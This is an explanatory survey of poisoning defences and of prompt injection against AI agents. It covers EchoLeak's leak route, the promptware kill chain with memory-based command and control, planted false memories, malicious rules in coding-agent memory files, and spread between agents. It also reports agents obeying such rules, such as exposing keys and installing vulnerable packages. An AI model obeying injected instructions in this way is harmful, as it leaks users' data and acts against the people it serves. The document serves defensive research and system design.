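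Newer methods try to extract what a model has learned but doesn't reveal. The Center for AI Safety newsletter *Diffusion LLMs for Adversarial Attack Generation* reports results suggesting that auditors could find hidden goals this way. Researchers have validated these methods only on fairly small models deliberately trained to hide something, so it is unclear how well the methods work on leading models.

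### Voting among separately trained models

None of these defences comes with a guarantee. Levine and Feizi (2020), in *Deep Partition Aggregation*, found one for classifiers. Their method works as follows:

1. A fixed formula assigns each training example to one of k groups, based only on the example's own content.
2. The developer trains k separate models, one on each group.
3. All k models classify each new input, and the category with the most votes wins.

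Adding a poisoned example changes only one group, so it can change at most one vote. In the worst case, that vote moves from the winner to the runner-up and narrows the margin by two. If the winner has n₁ votes and the runner-up n₂, the result can't change as long as the number of poisoned examples is at most

(n₁ − n₂) / 2

rounded down, with a small adjustment for ties. The guarantee holds whatever the examples contain. It works for much the same reason that Dullien's flat array resists a flipped bit, since each corruption can affect only one small part of the system. *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2023) notes that it also covers backdoors, provided the trigger has no effect without poisoned training data.

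To withstand 250 documents, the winner needs a margin of about 500 votes, or 501 if a tie would go against it. A margin that large requires at least 500 models, and with so few, all of them would have to agree.

Using more models also leaves less data to train each one, as in Levine and Feizi's experiments with handwritten digits and small photographs. The last column shows how many added or removed training images the method could withstand for at least half of the test images.

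| Data | Models | Training images per model | Accuracy | Guaranteed for at least half of test images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | 1,200 | 50 | 95.9% | 448 |
| Digits | 3,000 | 20 | 93.4% | 509 |
| Photographs | 50 | 1,000 | 70.2% | 9 |
| Photographs | 250 | 200 | 55.7% | 5 |
| Photographs | 1,000 | 50 | 44.5% | None |

Digits are simple enough that a model can learn something useful from 20 images. For photographs, using more models lowered the accuracy and weakened the guarantee, because the models were too inaccurate for their predictions to agree.

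Language models need far more data. Splitting the 260 billion tokens from the 250-document study into 500 groups leaves 520 million tokens in each. At 20 tokens per weight, that is enough for a model with 26 million weights, so the developer would train 500 models of that size instead of one with 13 billion weights.

The method is more practical for fine-tuning, where every model can start from the same pretrained weights. Ghitu and Wicker (2026), in *Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation*, divided 50,000 examples of tool use into 500 groups and fine-tuned a 1-billion-weight model on each. The models then voted on which tool to call. For the median request, an attacker would have to poison at least 249 examples to make the system call a different valid tool. The system chose correctly 67% of the time, compared with 40% for the original model. Running all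 500 models one after another on a single graphics card took 150 seconds per request, compared with 0.3 seconds for one model. More hardware could reduce the delay, but the total amount of computation would stay the same.

Longer replies are harder to protect because changing one token can alter every token after it. Ghitu and Wicker have the models vote on one token at a time, which is slow, or on whole phrases, which may split the vote among slightly different wordings. Their guarantee covers only the fine-tuning data. A backdoor already in the pretrained weights would be in all 500 models, so they could all vote for the output it triggers.

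Voting can help even when there are more poisoned examples than its guarantee covers. With 20 models, the guarantee covers at most nine. Ghitu and Wicker tested an existing attack that poisoned a tenth of the data, and in one case voting cut the attack's success rate from 48.9% to 5.7%.

*Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (2022) proposes that if even the most efficient learner needs n clean examples to get an answer right, no method trained on N examples can tolerate more than roughly N/n poisoned ones. If the conjecture is true, voting among models is within a constant factor of the best possible defence, as long as each model learns as efficiently as possible.

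## What can a single injected instruction do to an AI agent?

An injected instruction can work as soon as an agent reads it, whereas a poisoned document must first get through a developer's filters and a training run. Anyone who can write an email can write an injected instruction. In published demonstrations, single emails, web pages and calendar invitations have made agents leak files, stream video of their users and run an attacker's code. The best models now resist nearly all the injections in their developers' tests, but an attacker can keep trying.

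### Why a model may obey text it was only asked to read

An agent's conversation consists of separate messages, but the model receives them as one sequence of tokens. *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (Hofer, Debenedetti and Tramèr, 2026) describes how a template joins the developer's instructions, the user's request and the output of each tool, and inserts special markers to show where each part begins and ends. Only these markers distinguish the parts, and the model processes every part with the same weights and attention mechanism, which determines how much each earlier token affects the next one. A sentence in an email can therefore affect the model's next action in the same way as a sentence from the user.

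Developers can train a model to give the user's text priority over a tool's output, but this only makes the model less likely to follow instructions in that output. A processor won't run anything stored in non-executable memory, but a language model has no equivalent protection.

The attacker also doesn't have to explain how the agent works, because the context window already contains the list of tools, the format for calling them, and often the names of files and contacts. Hofer and colleagues point out that an injection only has to steer the model towards using this information.

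Even a model that could identify the source of every token would sometimes have to judge whether to follow an instruction. *The Devil is in the Context* (Chang, Nikolić and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a document containing a request to send a finished report to a certain address. If the user asked for a summary, the agent should mention the request but not act on it. If the user asked the agent to carry out the document's instructions, it should send the report. The sentence is the same in both cases, so no filter can classify it correctly without taking the user's task into account.

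### Why SQL injection has a fix and prompt injection doesn't

Simon Willison coined the term "prompt injection" in September 2022, by analogy with SQL injection, an attack that makes a database run part of a user's text as a command.

Parameterised queries prevent this. The program first sends the database a query with a gap in it, such as

SELECT * FROM customers WHERE surname = ?

The database parses this and sets the command's structure. The program supplies the surname separately, and the database only compares it with the surnames it has stored. The surname O'Brien now works, and if someone types a command into the same box, the database looks for a customer with that surname and finds none.

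The fix for SQL injection works because SQL's grammar separates commands from values, and a value never needs to change the command's structure. Neither is true of a prompt. A model doesn't parse its input into a command with slots for values, and it can't summarise an email unless the email affects its output.

Some researchers have tried to build the distinction between instructions and data into the model, for example by transforming the numbers that represent data tokens so that they differ from those for instructions. Brodt, Feldman and colleagues (2026), in *The Promptware Kill Chain*, count this among the few preventive measures, but they judge that it restricts conversation and requires developers to redesign the system. The model also still has to learn to use the distinction, whereas a database can finish parsing a query before it receives the data.

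Brodt and colleagues also note that a malicious query has the same effect on a database every time, while an injected instruction may fail nine times and work on a model the tenth.

### From one email to a data leak

EchoLeak (CVE-2025-32711), a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, shows how much an agent's permissions matter. Reddy and Gujral reconstruct the attack from the findings of Aim Security, which discovered it in January 2025. The table lists each stage and the ordinary feature that made it possible.

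| Stage | What happened | What made it possible |
|---|---|---|
| Delivery | The attacker emailed an employee | Outsiders can send the employee email |
| Retrieval | The employee later asked Copilot a question, and Copilot fetched the email along with other material | Copilot can search the user's mail |
| Collection | The model followed the email and picked out sensitive details | Copilot can read any file the user can read |
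| Output | The model put those details into the web address of an image in its answer | Copilot's answers can include images |
| Leak | The user's software requested the image, which sent the address and the details in it to the attacker | The software loads images automatically |

Copilot had permission to read the files because the employee did, and the attack couldn't have reached a file the employee lacked access to. Copilot couldn't send emails on its own, so the leak depended on how the employee's software displayed an answer.

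The email had to get past the injection classifier, a filter that removed outside links from answers, and a list of sites from which the software could load images. All three safeguards checked the text or the link for anything suspicious, but none limited what Copilot could read while an outsider's email was in its context.

Microsoft rated the flaw 9.3 out of 10 for severity, according to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), while the US National Vulnerability Database gave it 7.5. The same paper describes ShadowLeak, a similar flaw in ChatGPT's Deep Research tool that OpenAI fixed in August 2025. An email could make the tool search the user's inbox and send what it found to an outside address. The tool sent the data from OpenAI's servers, so an employer monitoring its own network might have seen nothing.

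Such leaks can happen when an agent reads untrusted content, has access to private data and can communicate with the outside world, a combination Willison calls the "lethal trifecta". An assistant that summarises email and displays images meets all three conditions.

### The promptware kill chain

Many injections do more than cause a single leak. Brodt and colleagues call a prompt that behaves like malware "promptware". They divide a promptware attack into seven stages, adapting the "kill chain" that security analysts use for conventional attacks. They classified 36 studies and incidents from February 2023 to January 2026. The counts below come from adding up the stages in their list.

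| Stage | What happens | Cases out of 36 | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Initial access | The instruction enters the model's context | 36 | Researchers put one in the title of a Google Calendar invitation |
| Privilege escalation | The model does something its training or its developer forbids, which is often called jailbreaking | 33 | Someone posed as an administrator to Freysa, an agent that controlled a cryptocurrency wallet |
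| Reconnaissance | The prompt gets the model to reveal its tools and data | 1 | In a 2024 demonstration, the model's answers determined the attack's next step |
| Persistence | The instruction survives beyond one exchange | 17 | SpAIware stored one in ChatGPT's long-term memory |
| Command and control | The attacker sends the agent new instructions | 2 | ZombAI made ChatGPT fetch them from a web page |
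| Lateral movement | The attack reaches other applications, agents or users | 11 | Morris II spread from one email assistant to another |
| Actions on objective | The attacker gets the intended result | 36 | Freysa transferred $47,000 |

An attack can skip stages or combine them. In the calendar case, the user only had to ask Google's assistant about upcoming meetings. The assistant read the invitation's title, opened Zoom and streamed video of the user. This attack had no command and control stage. It also skipped reconnaissance, because the researchers already knew which tools the assistant had.

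None of the three cases from 2023 had more than three stages. Seven of the 12 from 2024 had at least four, as did 15 of the 21 from 2025 and January 2026. No case had more than five. The trend is plausible, since agents gained memory and more tools over the same period, but the counts are weak evidence for it. Brodt and colleagues chose prominent cases, many of them researchers' demonstrations, so the rise partly reflects what researchers found worth publishing. They also interpret some stages loosely. They define privilege escalation as jailbreaking, but for EchoLeak they apply the term to Copilot's automatic mixing of the email with internal documents, which is how Copilot normally worked.

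Command and control is the rarest stage apart from reconnaissance, and it gives the attacker the most power. In the ZombAI demonstration of October 2024, a web page made ChatGPT save an instruction in its memory. From then on, ChatGPT repeatedly checked a page on the code-sharing site GitHub for new commands, which the attacker could change at any time without another injection. In the second case, Reprompt, Microsoft's Copilot kept fetching new prompts from the attacker's server during a session.

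This gives the attacker open-ended control of the agent itself. The attack only requires a model that follows ordinary requests and can look up new ones, so it doesn't depend on the theoretical result that a prompt can express any computation. Other attacks gained open-ended control more conventionally, through injections that made the coding agent Devin and an early version of Claude's computer-use tool download and run malware. The attacker then controlled the machine and no longer needed the model.

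*The Promptware Kill Chain*, an essay for a general audience by the same four researchers on Schneier on Security, concludes that nobody can fix prompt injection in current language models. It advises developers to assume that some injections will get in and to concentrate on stopping the later stages of an attack.

### Planting a false memory

An assistant with long-term memory saves facts about its user and brings them back in later conversations. Pulipaka, Hlebik and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden in Memory*, tested whether a document from an outsider could make an assistant save a false one. The attacker in their study can't see the memory and takes no part in later conversations. The attack works only if three things happen, so its overall success rate is the average of

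I(saved) × I(retrieved) × I(used)

where each I is 1 if that step happens and 0 if it doesn't. The assistant has to save the false memory, retrieve it in a later conversation and then act on it.

The researchers tried 700 combinations of documents and false memories on six models. The table shows the results for the 200 meant to change how an agent uses its tools. In these tests, the model itself chose what to save. The last two columns are for later requests on a related subject.

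| Model | Saved the false memory | Retrieved it later | Acted on it once retrieved |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 97.0% | 98% | 83% |
| GPT-5.5 | 91.5% | 96% | 79% |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | 88.5% | 95% | 80% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 81.0% | 95% | 82% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 67.0% | 95% | 89% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 6.5% | 94% | 60% |

The models differ mostly at the first step. Multiplying Claude's three rates gives about 4%, even though it usually acted on a false memory once it had one. False preferences and beliefs, of which Claude saved 64.2% and GPT-5.5 saved 99.8%, were easier to plant than instructions about tools.

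In a set-up where a separate program manages the memory, the whole attack succeeded between 41.0% and 73.9% of the time for preferences and beliefs, and between 3.0% and 66.0% for actions, depending on the model, when the later request was related to the false memory. When the request was about something else, the attack succeeded at most 5% of the time, largely because the memory program seldom retrieved the false memory. The researchers also tried 25 of the successful attacks on the public websites of ChatGPT and Claude, and 24 worked on each site.

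### Rules that survive a refusal

Coding agents often keep their memory in text files that they load at the start of a session. In *Bad Memory*, Gadgil, Alexander and colleagues (2026) studied what happens once a malicious rule is already in such a file. They built a workspace for a fictional software engineer and planted three rules, one at a time: to add code that exposes the user's private security key, to install an outdated software package with known flaws, and to recommend a particular credit card. They then gave the agent an ordinary task, ten times for each combination of rule and model.

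| Model and agent | Exposed the key | Installed the package | Recommended the card |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 in Claude Code | 80% | 100% | 10% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 in Claude Code | 0% | 90% | 0% |
| GPT-5.2 in Codex | 30% | 0% | 40% |
| GPT-5.5 in Codex | 0% | 80% | 100% |

Ten trials are too few for precise rates. When the researchers repeated the key-exposure test with Haiku, the result was 60% instead of 80%. But the larger differences are clear enough. The two stronger models never exposed the key, which would have been plainly wrong, but both usually installed the package, which looked like a normal project requirement.

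Refusing a rule didn't necessarily remove it. Opus refused to expose the key in every trial, but whenever the researchers ran several sessions in a row, the rule was still in the file at the end. With the credit card rule, Opus typically warned the user and offered to delete the lines. It is reasonable to ask before editing someone's files, but a weaker model might load the same file the next day. GPT-5.2 never installed the package, but in one case it copied the rule into a more trusted file. Haiku exposed the key in 60% of first sessions and 100% of second ones. Gadgil and colleagues think the code left over from the first session made the same code look normal in the second.

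The two memory studies seem to disagree about how easily an outsider can write to memory. Gadgil and colleagues found it hard to make an agent change its own memory files through outside content, and suspect that agents treat those files as privileged. But they tried this only in an initial exploration, whereas Pulipaka and colleagues used an automated search to find attacks that worked. The systems also differ, since an assistant's memory tool exists to save facts that come up in conversation. An attacker may not need an injection, because people share memory files online and copy them into their own projects.

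An agent can easily lose track of where an instruction came from once it is in memory. *MemHarmBench* (2026) notes that an agent may keep an outsider's instruction as a rule or preference and apply it after the original page is gone. Chang and colleagues add that the stored rule may enter the context as trusted guidance, so a defence that restricts only untrusted content no longer covers it. This is an example of what Cohen and Fogel call trust laundering.

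### Spread between agents

An injection can also spread by making an agent pass it on. Morris II, an injection that researchers demonstrated in March 2024, targeted email assistants that drew on earlier messages to draft replies. It made the assistant copy the injected text into new emails, along with private data. When the user sent one, the recipient's assistant could retrieve it and do the same. AgentHopper, from 2025, spread between coding assistants through shared code repositories.

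Whether an infection grows depends on a simple product. If each infected agent passes the instruction to c others and each of them obeys with probability p, it causes

R = c × p

new infections on average. The infection tends to grow when R is above 1 and die out when it is below. At a success rate of 5%, an agent that writes to ten others causes half a new infection, but one that writes to 100 causes five. A rate that seems low for one agent can still be enough in a well-connected organisation.

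Testing agents one at a time can miss attacks that reach them through other agents. *Propagating Unsafe Actions in LLM Controlled Multi-Robot Collaboration via Single Robot Compromise* (2026) reports that GPT-5.1 got a perfect score of 100 for resisting malicious prompts. When the prompts came through messages from another robot, the same model scored 0.62 for infectiousness and 0.77 for obedience. GPT-4o had a lower security score, 91.2, and a higher infectiousness score, 0.76. Attacks through messages probably work because robots in a team have to act on each other's messages to get anything done.

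*Beyond Single-Model Injection* (2026) tested 14 ways of attacking a system of six agents. Injections succeeded 31.2% of the time at first, and 4.2% after the researchers added four defences to the system's architecture.

A short warning can sometimes help stop an idea from spreading between agents. In *Mind Viruses* (2026), agents kept a file describing their own character, and researchers gave one agent an idea that encouraged its own spread. Some agents passed it on willingly, including one that wrote that it saw nothing deceptive in the request and found the idea interesting. Adding a paragraph to the agents' files warning them about self-spreading ideas was very effective at preventing the spread. In many cases the warned agent even persuaded the infected one to rewrite its file. But a warning like this is only more text in the context, and similar measures have done worse against attackers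 who knew about them.

### How often injections succeed now

Injected instructions succeed much less often than they did in 2024. *Beyond Single-Model Injection* cites a benchmark from that year in which GPT-4 followed 24% of the injections across 1,054 cases. In 2026, OpenAI tested its models with attacks from GPT-Red, an AI system it built to find such weaknesses. Instructions hidden in outside content succeeded 3.77% of the time against GPT-5.6 Sol and 2.94% against the related GPT-5.6 Luna, according to TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks*. Users who directly tried to override the developer's instructions succeeded against Sol only about 0.05% of the time. Against Astra, 0.21% of the hidden instructions succeeded, according to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026).

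Anthropic also reported progress in June 2026, writing that Claude Mythos 5 had the best result so far on an injection benchmark by the security company Gray Swan. Digital Applied (2026), a consultancy that read the full document, quotes a 0.41% success rate on coding tasks for attacks that adapted to the model's responses, down from 2.09% for Claude Opus 4.8. Those tests allowed 200 attempts per scenario. In September, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) described Claude Mythos 5.1 as its most robust model yet on an external injection benchmark.

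These are rates in tests, not the chance that someone will break into a particular company. That chance depends heavily on how often an attacker tries. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds is

1 − (1 − p)^k

| Success rate per attempt | 10 attempts | 100 attempts | 1,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.77% (GPT-5.6 Sol) | 32% | 98% | Almost 100% |
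| 0.21% (GPT-6 Astra) | 2% | 19% | 88% |

Real attempts aren't independent. If a model resists an attack because the task gives the attack no way to work, repeating it won't help, so the table may overstate the danger. The table may also understate the danger, because an attacker can learn from each failure. But a thousand suspicious emails also give a defender many chances to notice the attack.

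Hofer and colleagues measured how repeating an attack affects its success, using 80 pairs of a user's task and an attacker's goal. Their best attack succeeded against GPT-5 about 5% of the time, but at least one of four independent attempts worked in 30% of the pairs. Four single tries at 5% each would succeed in at most 20% of pairs, so each attempt presumably involved several tries. The same type of attack succeeded 45.2% of the time against Qwen3-4B, a small open model. Attacks developed on small open models didn't transfer to GPT-5, so an attacker needs to practise on the target model or something close to it. Attackers can usually do this with a commercial model by paying for access.

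People have also attacked agents in two public competitions described by Chang and colleagues. One targeted an email assistant and produced 208,095 different attacks, and the other covered 41 scenarios, including coding and computer use. Such contests test models against human ingenuity, but a large set of attacks isn't necessarily varied. Chang and colleagues sort injections by nine yes-or-no properties, such as whether the user can see the instruction, whether it waits for a condition and whether it tries to change the agent's memory. These properties allow 512 possible types. In nine benchmarks, most attacks were visible, immediate and contained in a single piece of text, and 13% of the possible pairs of properties never appeared.

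### Training models to resist, and detecting what gets through

There is a good case for training because it leaves the agent's tools and abilities intact, adds no confirmation steps, and applies wherever the model is used. It can also help with cases that fixed rules handle badly. If an attacker hijacks a colleague's email account, a rule to trust internal email will let the attacker's message through, but a trained model may still detect that the request makes no sense.

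In adversarial training, a developer repeatedly attacks the model and trains it to continue the user's task instead of following the injected instruction. The method needs good attacks, which people are slow to produce. OpenAI compared GPT-Red with human testers in scenarios that GPT-Red hadn't trained on. GPT-Red found a successful attack on GPT-5.1 in 84% of them, and the humans found one in 13%. OpenAI credits training against GPT-Red for Astra's improvement.

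Detectors, the other common approach, inspect outside content before or while the model processes it, and developers can add them without retraining the model. Pulipaka and colleagues tested two kinds on their poisoned documents. The first was a language model that scans a document and marks the part to remove. The best scanner, based on the open model Gemma-4-26B, scored above 0.96 out of 1 for locating the injected text. The second was a probe, a small classifier that reads a model's internal activity. Probes trained on as few as 125 documents reached an AUROC above 0.95, which means they would score a random poisoned document higher than a random clean one more than 95% of the time.

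As with filters for training data, a detector with such scores can still raise many false alarms. If one document in 10,000 contains an injection, a detector that catches 95% of injections and wrongly flags 1% of clean documents raises about 105 false alarms for each injection it catches, so users might soon turn it off.

Detectors can also miss attacks. Chang and colleagues point out that a detector that inspects each document separately may not catch an attack split between two places. Some detectors give the agent a test task and check whether outside text disrupts it, but an instruction triggered only by a particular request stays inactive during the test. A detector may also not understand a language or encoding that the model does.

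Developers can also add a few sentences telling the model to distrust outside content. Pulipaka and colleagues refined such instructions with an optimisation program, then let the attacker adapt to them. The instructions cut the rate at which GPT-5.5 saved false preferences and beliefs to memory from 99.8% to 1.2%, but the adapted attack raised it to 15.2%. On Kimi K2.6, the rate fell from 95.0% to 6.2% and then rose to 64.6%. With the same instructions, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro stayed at zero even against the adapted attack.

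The general objection to both training and detectors is that attackers can adapt to get past them. Attackers who adapted to each of 12 published defences bypassed them more than 90% of the time, according to Gadgil and colleagues' summary of work by Nasr and colleagues.

Developers have since started using adaptive attackers in their own work, and the low rates for Astra and the recent Claude models come partly from such tests. This partly answers the objection, since testing a defence only against old attacks proves little. But OpenAI's main figure for Astra comes from GPT-Red, the same kind of attacker it used for training, so the model may do worse against a different kind. Gray Swan's benchmark is a useful check because an outside company runs it.

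Small changes to familiar attacks can also produce unfamiliar ones. Chang and colleagues took 40 cases from AgentDojo, the benchmark that Hofer and colleagues used, and altered properties such as whether the injection related to the user's task. Some of the new versions succeeded where the originals had failed.

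## Which agent designs keep an injected instruction from spreading?

Neither training nor detectors stop every injection, so some researchers assume the model will sometimes obey one and design agents to limit what it can then do. Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues (2025) argue in *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* that once an agent has taken in untrusted input, it must be impossible for that input to trigger an action with harmful side effects. They doubt that general-purpose agents can meet this standard with current models, so they propose agents that can do less.

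The designs are easiest to compare on a single task. An employee of an online shop asks an agent to answer the latest email from a customer, who wants to know when order 1043 will arrive. The agent reads the email, looks up the order and replies. An attacker might use such an email to try to make the agent forward the shop's inbox or reveal another customer's address.

### Six design patterns

Several of the six patterns use a quarantined model, which is a language model that can read text but has no tools.

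| Pattern | How the agent handles the email | What the email can still influence |
|---|---|---|
| Action selector | The model picks "send order status" from a fixed menu, and ordinary code does the rest | Whatever the code reads from the email, such as the order number |
| Plan-then-execute | The model commits to three tool calls before reading the email | Which order the agent looks up and what the reply contains |
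| Map-reduce | A quarantined model reads each email separately and may return only a simple value, such as a number | The value for that one email |
| Dual LLM | A planning model directs the tools, while a quarantined model reads the email and stores its results in variables that the planning model can't open | The contents of the variables, including the reply |
| Code-then-execute | The planning model writes a complete program before any model reads the email | The values in the program and which of its existing branches runs |
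| Context minimisation | The system turns a customer's question into a database query, then deletes the question | The query, but not the wording of the answer |

The action selector is the safest design because the model never reads the email. But a programmer has to anticipate every kind of request, and the agent loses most of the flexibility that makes a language model worth using.

With plan-then-execute, the agent can't forward the inbox because its plan contains no such step. An injection could still change the order number or make the agent hide private details in the reply in invisible characters. The plan also protects less when it uses powerful tools. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues describe an agent that plans to search for files and move them. An injection could use those commands to find sensitive files and put them on a public drive.

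Map-reduce suits tasks that involve many documents. If an agent has to collect this month's invoices, a malicious file can trick the quarantined model into calling it an invoice, but it can't change how any other file is handled. An attacker could get the same result by sending a real invoice.

In the dual LLM pattern, which Simon Willison proposed in 2023, the planning model can tell a tool to use a variable, and ordinary software inserts the variable's contents only when the tool runs. This protects the planning model but not the contents, because a quarantined model that reads both an attacker's email and private records can still copy the records into a reply to the attacker.

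Context minimisation guards against injections in the user's own request. A customer who asks a car dealer's chatbot for a quote might add an instruction to offer a huge discount. If the system deletes the customer's message after looking up the price, the instruction is gone by the time the model writes its answer.

### CaMeL: a program written in advance

CaMeL, which Edoardo Debenedetti and colleagues introduced in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* in 2025, is the best-known system of the code-then-execute type. Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026), in *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, describe how it works. A planning model turns the user's request into a Python program before it has seen any outside content. For the shop's task, the program might look like this:

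```
email  = read_latest_email()
number = quarantined_model("Find the order number", email)
record = look_up_order(number)
answer = quarantined_model("Answer the question", email, record)
send_email(to=email.sender, body=answer)
```

Ordinary software called an interpreter then runs the program. The quarantined model supplies the order number and the answer, and neither reaches the planning model. An injected instruction to forward the inbox has no effect, because no line of the program forwards anything. *CaMeLoT* (2026), a successor to CaMeL, explains that an injection can only change the value of a variable.

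A changed value can still do harm. If the email makes the quarantined model return a different order number, the program will look up someone else's order and send the details to the attacker. CaMeL therefore labels each value with its source and who may read it, and passes the label on to anything computed from that value. Before every tool call, the interpreter runs a policy, a short Python function that allows or blocks the call. Software that checks actions this way is called a runtime monitor.

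One policy might require that every recipient of an email have permission to read everything in it. If only the shop's staff and the customer who placed an order may read that order's record, an honest customer still gets an answer, but the interpreter blocks the reply to the attacker, who may not read the other customer's record.

### What the policies add and what they cost

Garby and colleagues ran CaMeL on the 16 banking tasks in AgentDojo, with CaMeL's policies switched on and off. They paired each task with each of nine attacks and repeated each combination three times. Some runs under attack didn't finish, so the totals in the last column differ.

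| Model | Policies | Tasks completed without an attack | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | Off | 32 of 48 (67%) | 1 of 240 |
| GPT-5.2 | On | 18 of 48 (37.5%) | 0 of 231 |
| MiMo-v2.5 | Off | 34 of 48 (71%) | 4 of 382 |
| MiMo-v2.5 | On | 18 of 48 (37.5%) | 0 of 357 |

Most of CaMeL's protection in this test came from writing the program in advance. In about two-thirds of the task-attack pairs, the attack needed a tool call that a program for that task would never contain. The policies stopped the five attacks that still succeeded, but they also cut the number of completed tasks almost in half. These proportions are rough because there were only 16 tasks, though the drop was similar for both models. Another group got a similar result on AgentDojo's tasks for the chat service Slack, where CaMeL with policies completed 7 of 21.

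Those five attacks still matter because a determined attacker would target the cases that a fixed program doesn't cover. In two of them, the user had asked the agent to read a file and follow its instructions precisely. The planning model wrote a program with a branch for each tool and let the file determine which branches ran. That program was a small interpreter for the file's contents, so the attacker could program it like a weird machine.

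Garby and colleagues also found gaps in CaMeL's labelling that let information about a secret escape without its label. One arises because CaMeL retries failed programs in a loop outside the part of the system that tracks labels. The researchers built an agent, Randori, to avoid such gaps. With GPT-5.2 it completed 36 of 48 tasks, and across three models two of 1,296 attacks on it succeeded.

Randori completes more tasks than CaMeL with policies, partly because its planning model can endorse data. Endorsing a piece of untrusted data means declaring in advance that the program may use it as if it were trusted. For example, the model might endorse the amount on a bill that the user has asked it to pay. Without endorsement, MiMo-v2.5 completed 26 tasks in Randori instead of 31, still more than the 18 it completed in CaMeL with policies. Endorsement is also risky, since both successful attacks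 went through data that the agent had endorsed.

### FIDES: labels for trust and confidentiality

*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) describes FIDES, an agent design developed at Microsoft. The planning model chooses one step at a time, as in ordinary agents, without needing a complete program in advance, while the surrounding software labels all the data.

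Each label has two parts. The first is either trusted or untrusted, and anything computed from both kinds of data counts as untrusted. The second is the set of people who may read the data. If the agent combines x and y to produce z, then

readers(z) = readers(x) ∩ readers(y)

so only people who may read both x and y may read z. Suppose the shop's staff and the attacker may read the attacker's email, while the staff and a different customer may read that customer's order. Only the staff may then read a reply based on both.

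Costa and colleagues use two basic policies. One allows a tool call with real consequences only if the decision to make it rests on trusted data. The other allows the agent to send data to a set of recipients R only if

R ⊆ readers(data)

If the planning model read the customer's email directly, all its later decisions would count as untrusted, and the first policy would stop it from replying. The policy would then act as a fence, a rule that withdraws tools from an agent once it has read untrusted content. A fence is safe, but here it would make the task impossible.

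FIDES avoids this by hiding untrusted data in variables before the planning model sees it. For the shop's task, the planning model fetches the email but receives only a variable's name. It uses a quarantined model to find the order number in that variable, looks up the order, then has the quarantined model draft an answer and sends it. The email's text never enters the planning model's context, so the decision to reply remains trusted. The planning model can also read a variable's contents, which CaMeL doesn't allow, but it then loses access to many of its tools.

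The labels track data that the agent copies or transforms, but not what an observer might infer from the agent's choice of tools. For example, if the agent sends a reply only when an account is overdrawn, an observer might infer the overdraft from the fact that it replied. Costa and colleagues decided that blocking such inferences would rule out too many ordinary tasks.

FIDES was tested on all four sets of AgentDojo tasks, using OpenAI's GPT-4o. The count of successful attacks leaves out cases that the benchmark had misjudged.

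| Agent | Successful attacks | Office tasks completed | Travel | Banking | Slack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic, no policies | 152 | 75% | 70% | 99% | 93% |
| Basic, with policies | 0 | 37% | 73% | 38% | 20% |
| FIDES, no policies | 21 | 64% | 50% | 65% | 64% |
| FIDES, with policies | 0 | 59% | 41% | 53% | 48% |

Costa and colleagues report that FIDES completed 8% more tasks than a basic agent under the same policies. Across the four sets, FIDES completed an average of 50% of tasks, while an unprotected agent completed 84%. A stronger model reduced this loss. FIDES completed 68% of travel tasks with o1, OpenAI's reasoning model at the time, compared with 41% with the weaker model, because o1 better understood how to use variables.

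The perfect security score depends partly on how the researchers labeled the data. They marked a type of data as untrusted if at least one of the benchmark's attacks used it. A company can't know in advance where attackers will put their instructions, so it would have to either mark more types of data as untrusted and have its agent complete fewer tasks, or risk trusting data that contains an injected instruction.

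Both systems also make extra calls to the quarantined model, which take time and use more tokens. Costa and colleagues had not tried to make FIDES efficient, and they don't report how much time or how many tokens these calls add.

### Letting through only a small answer

Some tasks require giving the planning model information from untrusted text. For example, if a customer's email might be about a delivery, a return or a complaint, the agent's next step depends on which it is.

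FIDES can restrict the quarantined model's answer to yes or no, or to one item on a fixed list. The software enforces this while the model is producing the answer, so even a model that has followed an injected instruction can't return anything else. Unlike a free-text answer, which can contain a whole new injection, an answer chosen from a short list carries too little information to contain an instruction. A choice among n options carries at most log₂ n bits, which is one bit for yes or no and about 1.6 bits for three options.

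Costa and colleagues add the answer's type to the data's label. A policy can then let an untrusted yes-or-no answer influence an important action but block an untrusted sentence from doing so. This follows LangSec's rule of using the least powerful language that is sufficient for the task.

The limit applies to each answer separately, so an agent that asks many questions gives an attacker more influence than a single answer does. Twenty yes-or-no answers can distinguish about a million cases. Garby and colleagues object that someone who inspects a single run can't tell whether a small value that got through was harmless or part of a leak. FIDES's published tests left the method out, so they don't show how well it works. Costa and colleagues found that most of the benchmark's tasks didn't need it.

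### Messages between agents

The shop might use one agent to manage the task and another to send email, and the combination may not be safe even if both run CaMeL. The managing agent's program inserts the drafted answer into a request such as "Send this reply to the customer". The email agent's planning model treats the whole request, including any injection in the draft, as coming from its user, and may write a program that carries out the injected instruction.

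Peters-Gill and colleagues demonstrated this with three agents based on GPT-5.2, each protected by CaMeL without policies. A user asked for a summary of job applicants, and an instruction in the database made the last agent also send the summary to an outside address. The first two agents ran exactly the same programs as they would have without the attack. Peters-Gill and colleagues call this "boundary laundering", which is a case of the trust laundering that Cohen and Fogel describe. Under mild assumptions, any system of several such agents has this weakness if one of its tools returns untrusted data.

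Multi-CaMeL sends instructions and untrusted data between agents separately, so the receiving planning model sees only the instructions. On a multi-agent version of AgentDojo, attacks succeeded 12.9% of the time with no protection, 0.2% with separate CaMeL agents and 0.0% with multi-CaMeL. The benchmark's attacks therefore rarely exploit the gap that multi-CaMeL closes, and closing it mainly protects against attackers who know about it. Multi-CaMeL also completed fewer tasks, although the loss was modest for the strongest models.

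CBCL, a message language that O'Connor presented at the 2026 LangSec Workshop, restricts messages to the deterministic context-free class, so the receiving agent can check a whole message before acting on it. Because agents in different businesses need different vocabularies, CBCL lets them define new "dialects" and send these to each other as messages.

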